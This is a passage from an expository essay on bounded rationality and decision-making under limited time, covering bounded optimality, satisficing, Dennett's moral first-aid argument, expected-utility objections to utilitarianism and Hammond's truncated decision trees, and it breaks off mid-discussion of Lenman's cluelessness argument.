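Russell and Subramanian's answer, published in 1995, is to stop asking for the best act or the best series of computations and ask for the best program. A program is bounded optimal if it does at least as well as any other program that the same machine can run in the same environment:

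l* = the program l in L(M) with the largest V(l, M, **E**)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, **E** is a set of possible environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs the program. V already includes the effects of acting late, so computing time needs no separate term. For example, a chess program that searched every game to the end would find a perfect move but score badly because it would lose on time.

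Russell and Subramanian give an example with three rules that a machine can use to pick an action. The quality of a rule is the expected reward from following its advice. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, rule 2 takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random time between 0 and 10 seconds, and the machine then follows the best rule it has finished. Some of the possible programs do as follows:

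| Program | Answers ready after | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 2 s | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Rule 2 | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Rule 3 | 7 s | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Rule 1, then rule 2 | 2 s and 7 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Rule 1, then rule 3 | 2 s and 9 s | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

Running rule 1 and then rule 2 is bounded optimal, and so is running rule 2 alone. Rule 3 produces the best recommendations but often doesn't finish before the deadline. If the deadline always came after 8 seconds, running rule 3 alone would be best.

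They also simulated a machine that sorts letters by postcode. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and slower neural networks read the postcodes more accurately. If the next letter arrives before any network has finished, the machine puts the current letter in a reject bin. The designers can load a series of networks, so that a quick answer is ready if a slower one runs out of time. When a letter arrived every 10 seconds on average, the best series did about 7 per cent better than the best single network. Its advantage grew as the arrivals became less regular.

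The sorting machine never predicts what will happen to a letter. It runs its networks in a fixed order and uses the output of the best one that has finished. Its designers chose that order by calculating the results of using it, so which program is best depends on consequences, even though the program itself doesn't predict them. The same would be true of a chess program that did no search but won more games than any other program on its machine.

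Exact bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster machine may need a different program. Russell and Subramanian therefore define an asymptotic version. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, for some number k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. In the version they mostly use, this must hold for the worst case in every sufficiently complex environment. The definition is useful only if k is fairly small.

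One benefit is that a program can have this property without knowing its deadline. Suppose a designer has a good program for each fixed deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and the machine runs them in order, keeping the latest answer. If the actual deadline is t seconds, the first program built for at least t seconds takes less than 2t. The earlier programs together take less time than that one, so the machine finishes them all within 4t seconds. A machine four times faster would finish them within t seconds, and its answer would be at least as good as that of a program built for exactly t seconds.

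### The designer's limits

An obvious objection is that designers have limited time too. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected score in chess tournaments, but nobody knows which. If the agent can't be expected to find the best computation, it seems unfair to expect the designer to find the best program. Asking how long the designer should search starts the regress again.

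Part of the reply is that the designer's work, like any stored rule, can be worth the effort if the program makes enough decisions. In small cases the designer can also find the exact answer. Given a list of rules with their running times and qualities, a standard method finds the best order quite quickly. Russell and Subramanian show that a designer who has to learn the rules and qualities from experience will do almost as well with enough data.

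The objection is correct for larger problems. Russell and Subramanian admit that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when there are many possible programs, and that the whole framework may prove inadequate. But bounded optimality is at least a standard that some program on the machine can meet, whereas usually no program could choose the perfect act in time.

### Stopping at the first good option

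Satisficing, the rule that Simon thought people mostly follow, avoids most of this calculation. The agent sets a standard, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that meets the standard, without comparing it with the rest.

In some cases this is exactly the right stopping rule. Suppose someone is looking for a hotel room. Each room she looks at is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her, and looking at one costs her 2 in time and trouble. If the best room so far is worth T, one more look improves it on average by

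(100 − T)² / 200

This equals 2 when T is 80, so she should take the first room worth 80 or more. On average she will see five rooms and take one worth 90, which leaves 80 after subtracting 10 for the looks. If she looked at 20 rooms and took the best, she would expect a room worth about 95, but subtracting 40 for the looks would leave only about 55. She can safely consider one look at a time here because seeing one room doesn't make it more useful to see another.

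To calculate the standard of 80, she had to know how good rooms tend to be. Someone who doesn't know this has to guess a standard or learn one by looking at rooms, and choosing a standard carefully takes more thought. Satisficing therefore simplifies the decision about when to stop but doesn't remove it. It can also lead to choices that look foolish afterwards.

In Thorstad's example, a woman going to a conference wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars, and includes breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Her method was sensible given the effort of searching, but she had more reason to book the room she rejected and would probably admit this if someone pointed it out.

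### Thorstad's two paradoxes

The first of Thorstad's paradoxes is rational irrationality, in which a sensible way of deciding can lead to an act that doesn't seem sensible. The economist Frank Knight accepted this contradiction in 1921, writing that when thinking takes more effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". The second paradox is the regress.

Many writers have answered the first by applying Simon's idea of procedural rationality to the act itself. On this view, the woman's hotel booking would be rational because she deliberated appropriately. Thorstad replies with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They used a quick method, and it may well be sensible to use such methods most of the time, because checking them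 all would take too long. But if good checking habits made every resulting answer rational, 10 cents would be a rational answer, and people who gave it would have no reason to change it.

Other philosophers have lowered the standard for acts, so that an act is right if its result is good enough. Michael Slote holds that a woman may sell her house for a satisfactory price even if she could get more without any delay, risk or trouble. Thorstad finds it hard to see why she should turn down free money that she could at least give to charity. Her case differs from the hotel search because she would save nothing by stopping early.

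Thorstad's own solution is to judge the choice and the way of making it separately, each by whether it has the highest expected utility. The woman at the conference booked the wrong room, but satisficing was the right way to decide. The effort of searching counts when judging her method but not when comparing the rooms. The contradiction disappears because the irrational choice and the rational method are different things. Thorstad adds that philosophers should study how people decide at least as much as what they do. Someone who borrows too much because she is busy keeping her family fed has made a bad choice by a reasonable process, which may affect what others owe her if she loses her home.

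He treats the regress in the same way. A person faces several separate problems, such as what to do, how to decide, and whether to trust her way of deciding. Each has its own best option, and she doesn't have to solve them all together. She probably faces only the first few levels of the regress, since people can't deliberately control their thinking at the twelfth. Even at the levels she can control, the best option may be to do nothing. She doesn't have to calculate either, because people often decide whether to keep thinking by how sure they feel.

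This is a convincing account of how to judge limited agents, and it explains why people call the same decision both sensible and mistaken. But it gives the chess player no new way to find out whether she should think for another minute. The best way to decide is the one with the highest expected utility, but that utility may be as hard to calculate as the best move.

### A test of satisficing in chess endings

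Salant and Spenkuch's working paper *Complexity and Choice* (2022) tested whether people satisfice, using about 227 million chess moves chosen by some 237,000 experienced players on Lichess between 2013 and 2020. The positions had at most six pieces, so tablebases give the exact result of every move and show which choices were mistakes. Each position had at least one winning move and at least one that didn't win.

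In one model, a player considers moves one at a time in random order and estimates the value of each, less accurately when the move is harder to judge. She plays the first move whose estimate is above a threshold between the value of a draw and that of a win. In a rival model, she estimates every move and plays the one with the highest estimate.

The models make opposite predictions about how often players choose winning moves that are hard to judge. Suppose there are three winning moves, all truly worth 1. The player always estimates X correctly. She estimates Y, the hardest to judge, at 0.4 or 1.6 with equal chances, and Z at 0.7 or 1.3 with equal chances. If she plays the move with the highest estimate, she plays Y half the time and X only a quarter of the time, because Y has the largest errors and so often has the highest estimate. If she instead considers the moves in random order and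 takes the first one she estimates above 0.5, she always accepts X but rejects Y half the time. She then plays X in 5 out of 12 cases and Y in 2 out of 12.

Salant and Spenkuch measured difficulty by the number of moves to checkmate, since a longer win usually means a larger tree to examine. Adding two moves to that distance lowered the chance that players chose a winning move by 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points, or 10 to 24 per cent of the average. Players also preferred shorter wins to longer ones within the same position. This fits satisficing and contradicts the rival model.

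Both models treat all winning moves as equally good, as a table of wins, draws and losses does, but a person with little time left may have good reason to prefer a quick win, because she is more likely to go wrong in a long one. Half of the choices took one second or less, and half the time players had no more than 22 seconds left on the clock. So a player who compared all the moves and allowed for her own later mistakes might also choose the shorter wins. The result is strong evidence that people don't compare every move as if they were going to play perfectly afterwards, but weaker evidence that they stop at the first good one.

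Players made mistakes in about 6 per cent of these positions. They went on to win 74 per cent of the time after a winning move and 31 per cent after a mistake. Players with titles such as grandmaster did much better than the others only when every winning move was hard to judge. Extra time also helped titled players more, which suggests that the value of thinking longer depends on how well someone thinks.

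The number of legal moves made almost no difference to the rate of mistakes once the researchers controlled for the shares of winning, drawing and losing moves. But replacing one losing move with a drawing move raised the rate of mistakes by 0.84 percentage points, or about 14 per cent of the average rate, presumably because a drawing move is easier to confuse with a winning one.

Evan Russek and colleagues studied whether people also think for longer when it would improve their decisions. They compared how long online chess players spent on each move with a chess engine's estimates of how much planning would improve the choice in that position. Players took more time where planning would help more, and the relation was stronger among better players. People could do this without calculating the value of computation. A player would show much the same pattern if she slowed down whenever she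 was unsure which of two moves to make and a mistake could lose the game.

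## What use is an ideal that nobody can calculate?

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that leads to the most happiness overall. Critics object that nobody has time to work out which act that is. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill replied that people don't make this complaint about navigation, even though sailors have no time to calculate the positions of the stars either. Sailors go to sea with the *Nautical Almanac* "ready calculated". Mill thought people likewise go through life with minds already made up on common questions of right and wrong.

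The American philosopher Daniel Dennett examines this reply in *The Moral First Aid Manual* (1986), a lecture on how people make moral decisions when short of time. The almanac is a yearly book of tables that lets a sailor quickly find the positions of the sun, moon, planets and major stars at any second of the coming year. It works much like a chess tablebase, because astronomers do the calculation once and every sailor can use the result. If "keep your promises" summed up such a calculation, lack of time would be no objection to utilitarianism.

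### Criterion and decision procedure

In his reply, Mill distinguishes a criterion for what makes an option right from a decision procedure for picking one. Pettit finds the same idea in other utilitarians. Henry Sidgwick wrote that people need not consciously aim at the end that makes their acts right. John Austin remarked that no sound utilitarian had ever thought a lover should kiss his mistress with the common good in mind.

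Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who call utilitarianism impractical had confused its criterion of right action with a method for making decisions. He made a similar case in a Polish journal in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* ("What should we expect of act utilitarianism?", 1973). One objection is that anyone who stops to compare the benefits of saving a drowning man with those of letting him drown has in effect chosen to let him drown. Bales allows that this may be a good objection to the method, but it doesn't show that the criterion is false. It even relies on the criterion, because the method is bad only if it leads people away from the right act. Similarly, someone in a burning building who stopped to calculate whether she would survive a jump might die in the fire, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are useless.

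The distinction doesn't answer every objection. Richard Brandt imagined a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked everyone to save fuel by keeping rooms no warmer than 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that nearly everyone else will comply, so he can heat his room to 70°F without harming the war effort. If everyone reasoned like this, the war would be lost, and Bales treats this as a problem with the method. But he concedes that the criterion has a serious fault if the criterion itself permits the Frenchman to stay warm while others make the sacrifice.

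Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, considered how calculation affects people's relationships. A man who helped his friends only after checking that this was best for everyone might become estranged from them. Railton asked whether such problems make consequentialism self-defeating. The online article *The Alienation Objection* describes his "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to living a life that meets the consequentialist standard but is not especially concerned with thinking like a consequentialist. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls such views indirect utilitarianism. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure that consists mostly of rules.

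Schwarz makes the same argument for expected utility in *Bounded Rationality*. Someone walking to a shop for soap could at any moment turn round, start running, check her shoelaces or hum the national anthem. She can maximise expected utility without comparing all of these. Schwarz cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer on how to catch a ball. The catcher moves so that the angle between her and the ball stays within a certain range, which takes her to where the ball comes down without her having to calculate its path. Plans and habits save effort too. Once the shopper has decided to go, she can keep walking unless something surprising happens. Schwarz concludes that, according to the theory, people should use such short cuts.

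He also suggests that people can make decisions easier by changing what they value. A person who values obeying orders can maximise her expected utility with little thought by doing as she is told. This doesn't help a utilitarian, because her criterion is everyone's happiness, whatever she comes to value.

### An almanac that nobody calculated

The catcher can trust her rule because she soon sees whether she has caught the ball, and a sailor can trust the almanac because astronomers calculated it. Dennett argues that moral rules lack both kinds of support. Nobody has derived them from utilitarianism or has a workable method for doing so, and philosophers don't agree on utilitarianism the way navigators agree on astronomy. Even two utilitarians with the same information can reach opposite conclusions. He cites Onora O'Neill's example of Garrett Hardin, who wanted drastic steps to stop short-sighted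 efforts to feed famine victims, and Peter Singer, who wanted drastic steps to feed them.

Dennett thinks weather forecasting is a better comparison than astronomy. In 1986, North American forecasters divided the atmosphere into about 100,000 cells, each roughly 30 miles across and 10,000 feet high, with fewer than a dozen measurements per cell. Calculating how conditions in the cells would change strained the largest supercomputers, and a forecast for the next 24 hours is useless if it takes 36 hours to produce. He imagines a weather bureau with a method that always forecasts tomorrow's weather correctly but takes a month to run. The staff instead look at the maps, apply favourite sayings such as "red sky at night, sailor's delight", and vote, and their forecasts are pretty good.

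He says ethics is like this bureau, except that meteorologists agree on the theory they can't use. The moral rules people follow are closer to *The Old Farmer's Almanac*, with its wise sayings and traditional advice, than to Mill's tables. He mentions one possible exception, the political scientist Robert Axelrod's rule for repeated dealings, which is to cooperate at first, then answer betrayal with betrayal and cooperation with cooperation. Axelrod proved that this rule has certain advantages, but only if the people involved care enough about their future dealings, and it is often hard to agree on whether they do.

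Dennett doesn't think utilitarianism's rivals do better. Followers of Immanuel Kant test the principle, or maxim, behind an act by asking whether everyone could adopt it. But an act can fall under any number of maxims, and the theory gives no practical way to choose which to test.

### No checkmate to work back from

In 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Dennett asked whether this was good or bad. Suppose a planner had known beforehand how likely some course of action was to lead to the accident. To calculate that action's expected utility, she would also have needed a number for how good or bad the accident would be. Seven years afterwards nobody could supply that number, and Dennett doubted that waiting longer would settle it. The accident might, for example, have frightened people into building safer reactors and so prevented a worse disaster.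 It might also have led them to burn more coal, which kills people too, and each of these effects would have further effects.

The builders of a chess tablebase work back from checkmate, and a program that can't search that far can try to stop at a quiet position. Dennett argues that life has no equivalent of either, because no result is ever final and no sign reliably shows that things have settled down enough to judge. A long quiet period followed the accident at Three Mile Island, but people still couldn't say how it had turned out.

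Chess programs have some of the same trouble, since a position that looks quiet can hide a trapped bishop. But they can learn from finished games, and AlphaZero could not have learned its estimates from its own games if none had ended. This seems to be the most important difference between chess and life. Life does provide many smaller results, such as whether a patient recovers or a borrower repays a loan, but Three Mile Island is a reason to doubt how much these reveal about the total.

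Dennett reports that many sceptics think telling people to bring about the best consequences is like telling an investor to buy low and sell high. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that neither piece of advice is empty, because each assumes a goal that some people don't share. Dennett agrees, but the sceptics' complaint was that nobody can follow the advice. The investor also has one advantage over the utilitarian, because she can see whether she made money once she has sold her shares.

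### A fellowship with 250,000 applicants

To show how people choose when they can't consider everything, Dennett imagines a philosophy department that has to award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country. It receives 250,000 valid applications, each with a long dossier. Reading them all properly would stop the department from teaching and use up the money for the award. When he put the problem to colleagues, most of them soon arrived at a procedure like this:

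1. **Too much to consider.** The department accepts that it can't read everything. It already has all the information it needs in the dossiers, so what it lacks is time. At an hour per dossier, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 125 years.
2. **Crude rules.** It makes a first cut using a few things that are easy to check, such as grades, the number of philosophy courses taken, and the weight of the dossier. Nobody thinks these are good measures of promise.
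3. **Chance.** It holds a lottery among the remaining candidates to get down to 50 or 100 finalists. The department gives up control over part of the decision but is still responsible for the result.
4. **Repair.** A committee reads the finalists' dossiers carefully and votes, which corrects some of the damage done by the crude rules and the lottery.
5. **Letting it stand.** Some people will say that the department should have used better rules or read 200 dossiers. The department lets the decision stand and gets on with other work.

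This procedure will almost certainly miss the best candidate. Suppose the first cut keeps 25,000 people and has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the best one. The lottery then picks 100 of them, so the best candidate has a 0.32 per cent chance of becoming a finalist. But the department is quite likely to find someone very good. Even 100 names drawn at random from all 250,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of including someone in the top 1 per cent, and a 99.4 per cent chance of including someone in the top 5 per cent. If the committee judges the finalists well, it gets most of the benefit of reading every dossier with a tiny fraction of the work.

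Dennett finds the same pattern inside each step. The department has two hours to discuss the problem and too many suggestions to consider, so the chairman ignores some members, allows a brief free-for-all, picks out a few points and calls a vote. A member wondering whether to speak up does something similar with her own thoughts. Dennett calls all of this satisficing, though the committee compares its finalists instead of taking the first one who is good enough.

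The department might claim that its procedure is the best possible, or only that it is the best it could think of. Dennett observes that people easily slip from the first claim to the second. Both claims depend on which limits people treat as fixed. In bounded optimality, for instance, the machine is fixed. The department might treat its deadline as fixed but ask whether it could have hired more readers, and next time it could restrict who may apply.

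### Reasons that end the discussion

A person making a decision also has to stop deliberating at some point. Dennett compares a person's thoughts to colleagues in a meeting who each keep raising the points that matter to them. A magic word can stop a computer program, but intelligent colleagues would ask why they should obey it, and they could question any justification they were given.

Dennett therefore thinks that deliberation needs "conversation-stoppers", considerations that appeal to reasonable people but discourage them from asking for more. His examples include "But that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise". He thinks none of these would survive unlimited questioning or should be completely exempt from questioning, but they usually last long enough for people to decide. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, dismissed natural rights as "nonsense upon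 stilts". Dennett replies that they may be good nonsense, because the stilts usually keep them above further questions.

Dennett uses a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter to show that more thought can do harm. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles with a button each. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if one person presses, those who didn't press get nothing. It seems obvious that nobody should press, but someone may start to wonder whether one of the others has doubts, and whether the others are wondering the same thing. Dennett says that even a groundless doubt can lead people to press.

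This is too strong for people who want to maximise their expected winnings. If each of the other 19 players has a 1 per cent chance of pressing, the chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83 per cent. Not pressing is then worth $826 on average, far more than the $100 from pressing. Pressing is better only when each of the others has more than about an 11 per cent chance of pressing. So a small doubt does harm only if it grows as each player reflects that the others must be having doubts too, which doesn't happen if players take the obvious answer and stop thinking.

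Ordinary life needs such stopping points too. Moral philosophers often ask what someone should do on hearing a drowning man call for help. Dennett thinks this is an easy case, because it is already clear what deserves attention. The hard problem is that people hear a thousand cries for help every day, with plenty of information about how to respond. They cope by ignoring most of the cries and continuing with their own projects. He thinks they could not justify the habits that let them do this, but doubts they could manage without those habits.

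### Rules can be tested without being derived

Bales answers the complaint that nobody has derived moral rules from utilitarianism by arguing that a criterion can be used to judge rules that came from somewhere else. On his account, a rule of thumb or a law works well if people's acceptance of it leads to more acts that are right by the criterion. The staff of the imaginary weather bureau never derived their sayings from physics, but they can compare each forecast with the next day's weather and drop the sayings that fail. In the fellowship example, Dennett himself judges that grades are a better guide than the number of letters in a candidate's surname. He doesn't need a calculation to judge this, but he does need to know that the department is looking for the most promising student.

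The same reply covers the lack of a workable method, since Bales never claimed that the criterion supplies one. He says he doesn't know how a utilitarian can tell in every case which act is best. He advises considering what has worked in similar situations and asking theorists for reliable procedures. This is a good answer to the charge of guesswork when results come quickly and often. For example, a hospital can compare two rules for prescribing a drug by counting how many patients recover under each. Dennett would welcome such tests, since he thinks a proper manual of moral first aid would need systematic experiments by psychologists.

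A record of results can include only what has happened so far, so it doesn't answer the point about Three Mile Island. Defenders would need a reason to think that the unknown later effects don't change which rule is better, and the debate about cluelessness is largely about whether they have one. These replies also don't settle the disagreement over which theory is right. That disagreement may matter less in practice than Dennett suggests, because almost any standard would favor a rule against murder.

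Utilitarians can accept most of what Dennett says about ending deliberation. If thinking longer would make the result worse, by their own criterion people should stop. J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian whom Bales quotes, followed rules of thumb when he had no time to consider the consequences, or when considering them wasn't worth the delay. Critics replied that he would still have to decide each time whether to follow the rule, which starts a regress. Thorstad's answer works here too, because stopping can be the best option even if nobody has calculated that it is.

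A harder problem is that a rule is better at ending deliberation if people don't think of it as a rule of thumb. People who believe that breaking a promise is simply wrong will stop there, but if they believe only that keeping promises usually has good results, they can always ask whether this case is an exception. So the results might be better by utilitarian standards if most people didn't believe in utilitarianism. Bernard Williams objected to social arrangements that depend on people misunderstanding how they work. Dennett dislikes them too, but he thinks we would be very lucky to find a fully open and rational way to become the people we want to be.

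### Expected consequences are harder to calculate

Many utilitarians respond to the objection that their theory is impractical by judging acts by their expected consequences instead of their actual ones. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that this makes the problem worse. He starts with an example from Frank Jackson, in which Dr Jill must treat a patient, John. She knows that one of two drugs, A and C, would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she doesn't know which is which. Drug B would certainly cure him, but with some unpleasant side effects.

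| Dr Jill's choice | Value of the result | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| Drug B | +75 | 75 |
| Drug C | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| No drug | −50 | −50 |

If only actual consequences count, she should prescribe whichever of A and C would cure him, which doesn't help her choose. If expected consequences count, she should prescribe B, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

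The calculation is easy only because the example leaves nearly everything out. Feldman found that American doctors can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, which gives about 288 million possible pairs, before considering doses. For each option, Dr Jill would have to list every way the world might turn out and give each a value and a probability. In one of these outcomes, John takes some aspirin, feels better, and fathers a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. No doctor has a number for how likely that is or how bad it would be. Feldman calls the task "double-daunting" because finding an option's expected utility requires considering every possible future, while finding its actual utility would require knowing only one.

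But the two tasks are difficult for different reasons. Dr Jill can't work out which drug is fatal, however long she thinks, because she lacks a fact. The expected utilities depend only on the evidence she has, so an agent with unlimited computation could work them out. Moving to expected consequences therefore replaces a missing fact with an enormous calculation, which is little use to people short of computation.

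One reply that Feldman considers comes from Smart, who accepted that people often can't assign exact probabilities and said that they would have to use imprecise methods, or even toss a penny. Feldman answers that someone who cares about actual consequences can use imprecise methods too. That is true, but the two kinds of guess can lead to different choices. Dr Jill knows that drug B won't turn out to be the best, so if she guesses which drug will be, she will choose A or C. If she roughly estimates expected utility instead, she will choose B and John will live. So the idea of expected consequences can improve a decision even when nobody can do the full calculation.

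Elizabeth Harman suggested that people may be able to see which option has the highest expected utility without calculating it, just as they can know other things without deriving them from every relevant fact. Feldman takes her to mean that someone could look at a long list of values and probabilities and intuit the answer, which he thinks only a mathematical prodigy could do. But her general point doesn't depend on anyone reading such a list. Chess masters often recognise a good move without much calculation, having learned from thousands of finished games. An experienced doctor may similarly recognise which treatment is best for the patient, but not which is best for the world over the next thousand years.

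Gustaf Arrhenius proposed using the value that Dr Jill would give each outcome if she believed everything she ought to believe. Feldman points out that Dr Jill would then also have to work out what she ought to believe. Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies had proposed that an agent average over different hypotheses about the chances, and called this rule practical because it uses only materials already in her mind. Feldman compares this to telling people to carve a statue as fine as Michelangelo's *David* because they can easily get a hammer, a chisel and a block of stone.

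Pettit prefers expected consequences for a reason other than ease of calculation. He thinks a criterion should let us judge whether someone was justified when she made her choice, and she can't be responsible for results that nobody could have expected. Feldman's argument about calculation doesn't affect this reason, but some of his cases count against any simple link between expected utility and blame. A drunk doctor who gives up on his sums and hands over the first bottle he finds is still to blame, even if that choice happens to have the highest expected utility. A careful doctor isn't to blame if a burst of solar radiation makes his calculator give the wrong answer.

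Using expected consequences doesn't answer the question about Three Mile Island either. Dennett's planner already had a probability for the accident but no value for it. She could instead try to list everything the accident might lead to, with a value and a probability for each outcome, but that is the list Dr Jill couldn't write.

Feldman doubts that impracticality was ever a good objection to utilitarianism, because he thinks Bales had already answered it. He suggests that someone who doesn't know what to do and wants to avoid blame could ask an expert, follow conventional morality or, if little is at stake, toss a coin. He would calculate expected utilities only in unusual cases, such as a medical decision with a few possible treatments, published success rates and no hurry.

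## What if the possible consequences cannot even be listed?

Feldman was willing to calculate expected utilities for a medical decision because someone had already listed the treatments and counted how many patients recovered after each. A chess player has an even better list, because the rules determine every legal move, every reply and every way the game can end. All she lacks is computation. Someone thinking of emigrating has no rules that determine what she could do, what might happen to her, or when to stop counting the results. She may miss the best option because it never occurs to her, and the outcome may depend on an event she has never imagined. She also has no final results to work back from, which was Dennett's point about Three Mile Island.

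### Savage's small worlds

Savage's theory of expected utility starts with a list of possible states of the world, each described so fully that it leaves out nothing the agent cares about. An act assigns a consequence to each state. Savage knew that nobody could write such a list, so he meant people to apply the theory to "small worlds", simplified models that ignore most of the differences between states.

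His best-known example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. With invented utilities and a 5 per cent chance that the egg is rotten, the small world looks like this:

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette: 6 | no omelette: 0 | 5.70 |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 5.5 | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 4.5 | 5.45 |
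| Throw it away | five-egg omelette: 5 | five-egg omelette: 5 | 5.00 |

The cook should use the bowl. But the value of "no omelette" depends on what happens next. If the shops are open, he can buy more eggs. If they are closed and guests are on their way, having no omelette might be worth −10. The bowl is then worth only 5.20, and he should use the saucer.

Savage recognised that a consequence in a small world is more like an act in a larger one, with uncertain results. Analysing the small world is sure to give the right answer only if its utilities correctly account for everything that happens afterwards, and the cook would have to analyse the larger world to know that they do. Savage left the choice of a small world to judgement and experience.

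### Putting a number where the tree stops

In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, the economist Peter Hammond (2026) presents a theory of agents who know that their model is too small. He starts with an agent who cuts some branches off a decision tree because they are too complicated to analyse. She can't work back from the cuts, because they have no consequences attached. She therefore gives each cut a "subjective evaluation", a number that estimates the expected utility she would have calculated for the missing branch if she could. The output of a chess program's evaluation function is the same kind of estimate, and so is the cook's −10.

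Hammond argued in earlier work that an agent in a finite tree should maximise expected utility. The argument assumes that her choice at each point depends only on the consequences still open to her, and that her preferences don't jump when probabilities change very slightly. The 2026 paper extends this to trees with cuts, and to trees that later gain new consequences and new states of the world. This is fairly easy because the proof can treat the number at a cut as another kind of consequence. The proof assumes that the tree is finite, grows in a finite number of steps, and contains only possibilities with a probability above zero.

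This shows how to use the numbers but not where to get good ones. Hammond says a fuller kind of rationality would require the agent's evaluations to be justified, but he leaves open what would justify them. He also discusses the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that experiences such as emigrating or becoming a parent can change what a person cares about. In those cases, the agent may not even know beforehand how she would rank the results.

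### Odysseus and the growing tree

When a tree gains branches that the agent hadn't considered, Hammond calls it "enlivened". His main example is Homer's story of the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. The sorceress Kirke (or Circe) warned Odysseus about them and then told him how to get past. Suppose that arriving late is worth 6, arriving early 10, arriving early after hearing the song 12, and dying −100:

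| What the sailor has thought of | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A short route near the island and a long one around it | Sail near | 10 |
| The Sirens, whom no sailor has ever managed to leave | Keep away | 6 |
| Blocking everyone's ears with wax | Sail near, with wax | 10 |
| Blocking only the crew's ears and tying Odysseus to the mast | Sail near and listen | 12 |

The sailors who died on the island had reasoned correctly from what they knew and chosen the best plan in the first row. Adding the Sirens to the tree changes the best route, and adding the wax changes it back. Each piece of advice adds to the list of possibilities Odysseus considers, whereas ordinary statistical learning would only make him more confident about the ones he already had in mind.

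The new possibilities also need probabilities. Suppose a sailor thinks the short route has a 90 per cent chance of a calm passage and a 10 per cent chance of a storm. He then hears about the Sirens and gives them a 50 per cent chance of catching him. A rule called reverse Bayesianism keeps the old possibilities in the same ratio, nine to one, so the chances of calm and storm become 45 and 5 per cent. The rule holds in Hammond's trees. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have described cases where the ratio ought to change, and Hammond accepts that these point to a limit of his approach.

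### Decide, enrich, decide again

Hammond recommends a cycle of three steps:

1. After each decision, cut the tree down to what can still happen.
2. Enrich what remains, using the time and attention that the first step has freed.
3. Find the best option in the enriched tree, take it, and start again.

A chess program also searches again after every move, but its new tree contains only positions that the rules already allowed. Steps 1 and 3 are routine if the model is simple, so Hammond's paper is mostly about step 2. He thinks satisficing also belongs in step 2, where an agent can settle for a model that is good enough, but should then take the best option within it.

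People can fail at step 2 even in chess. In a 2006 game against the program Deep Fritz, the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, made a queen move that allowed checkmate on the next move. He said afterwards that he had planned the line five moves earlier and had rechecked it many times. Hammond attributes the mistake to Kramnik rechecking an old model instead of looking afresh at the board.

His other example is a village that may deepen its well. The planners consider the cost of drilling, perhaps the cost of a stronger pump, and the effects on local prices and wages. Then somebody realises that the deeper well might lower the water table under neighbouring villages. Suppose the project is worth 40 to the village, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the neighbours share the water and would lose 200. Deepening the well is then worth 40 − 0.3 × 200 = −20, so the village should not do it. But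 once the planners know of this risk, they can also consider a new option, a groundwater survey. If the survey costs 5 and always gives the right answer, the village can survey first and deepen the well only if the neighbours do not share the water. This plan is worth 0.7 × 40 − 5 = 23.

An agent can also allow for surprises before she knows what they are. Hammond describes a consumer who saves for a future in which there may be goods that nobody has invented yet. She doesn't have to list the goods. In a simple version, she needs only her beliefs about how much she will wish she had saved, b, and how costly it will be to miss that amount, s. If the loss from saving x is s(b − x)²/2, and we ignore what she gives up now, she should save

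x = E[s × b] / E[s]

If b is equally likely to be 10 with s = 1 or 20 with s = 3, she should save (10 + 60)/4 = 17.5. This is more than the plain average of 15, because saving too little would do her more harm in the second case.

For similar reasons, she may prefer choices she can reverse. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher pointed out in 1974 that a society can build more later if it has built too little, but often can't undo building too much. Hammond suggests that the precautionary principle, under which governments avoid possibly harmful steps while scientists disagree, may be one way to allow for what a model omits. Cass Sunstein objects that the principle gives governments no guidance once they consider the whole range of risks.

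### Effects that nobody can foresee

No survey the village could pay for would show how deepening a well will affect the next thousand years. James Lenman argued in 2000 that such effects are a serious problem for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Sparing her seems good, but she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

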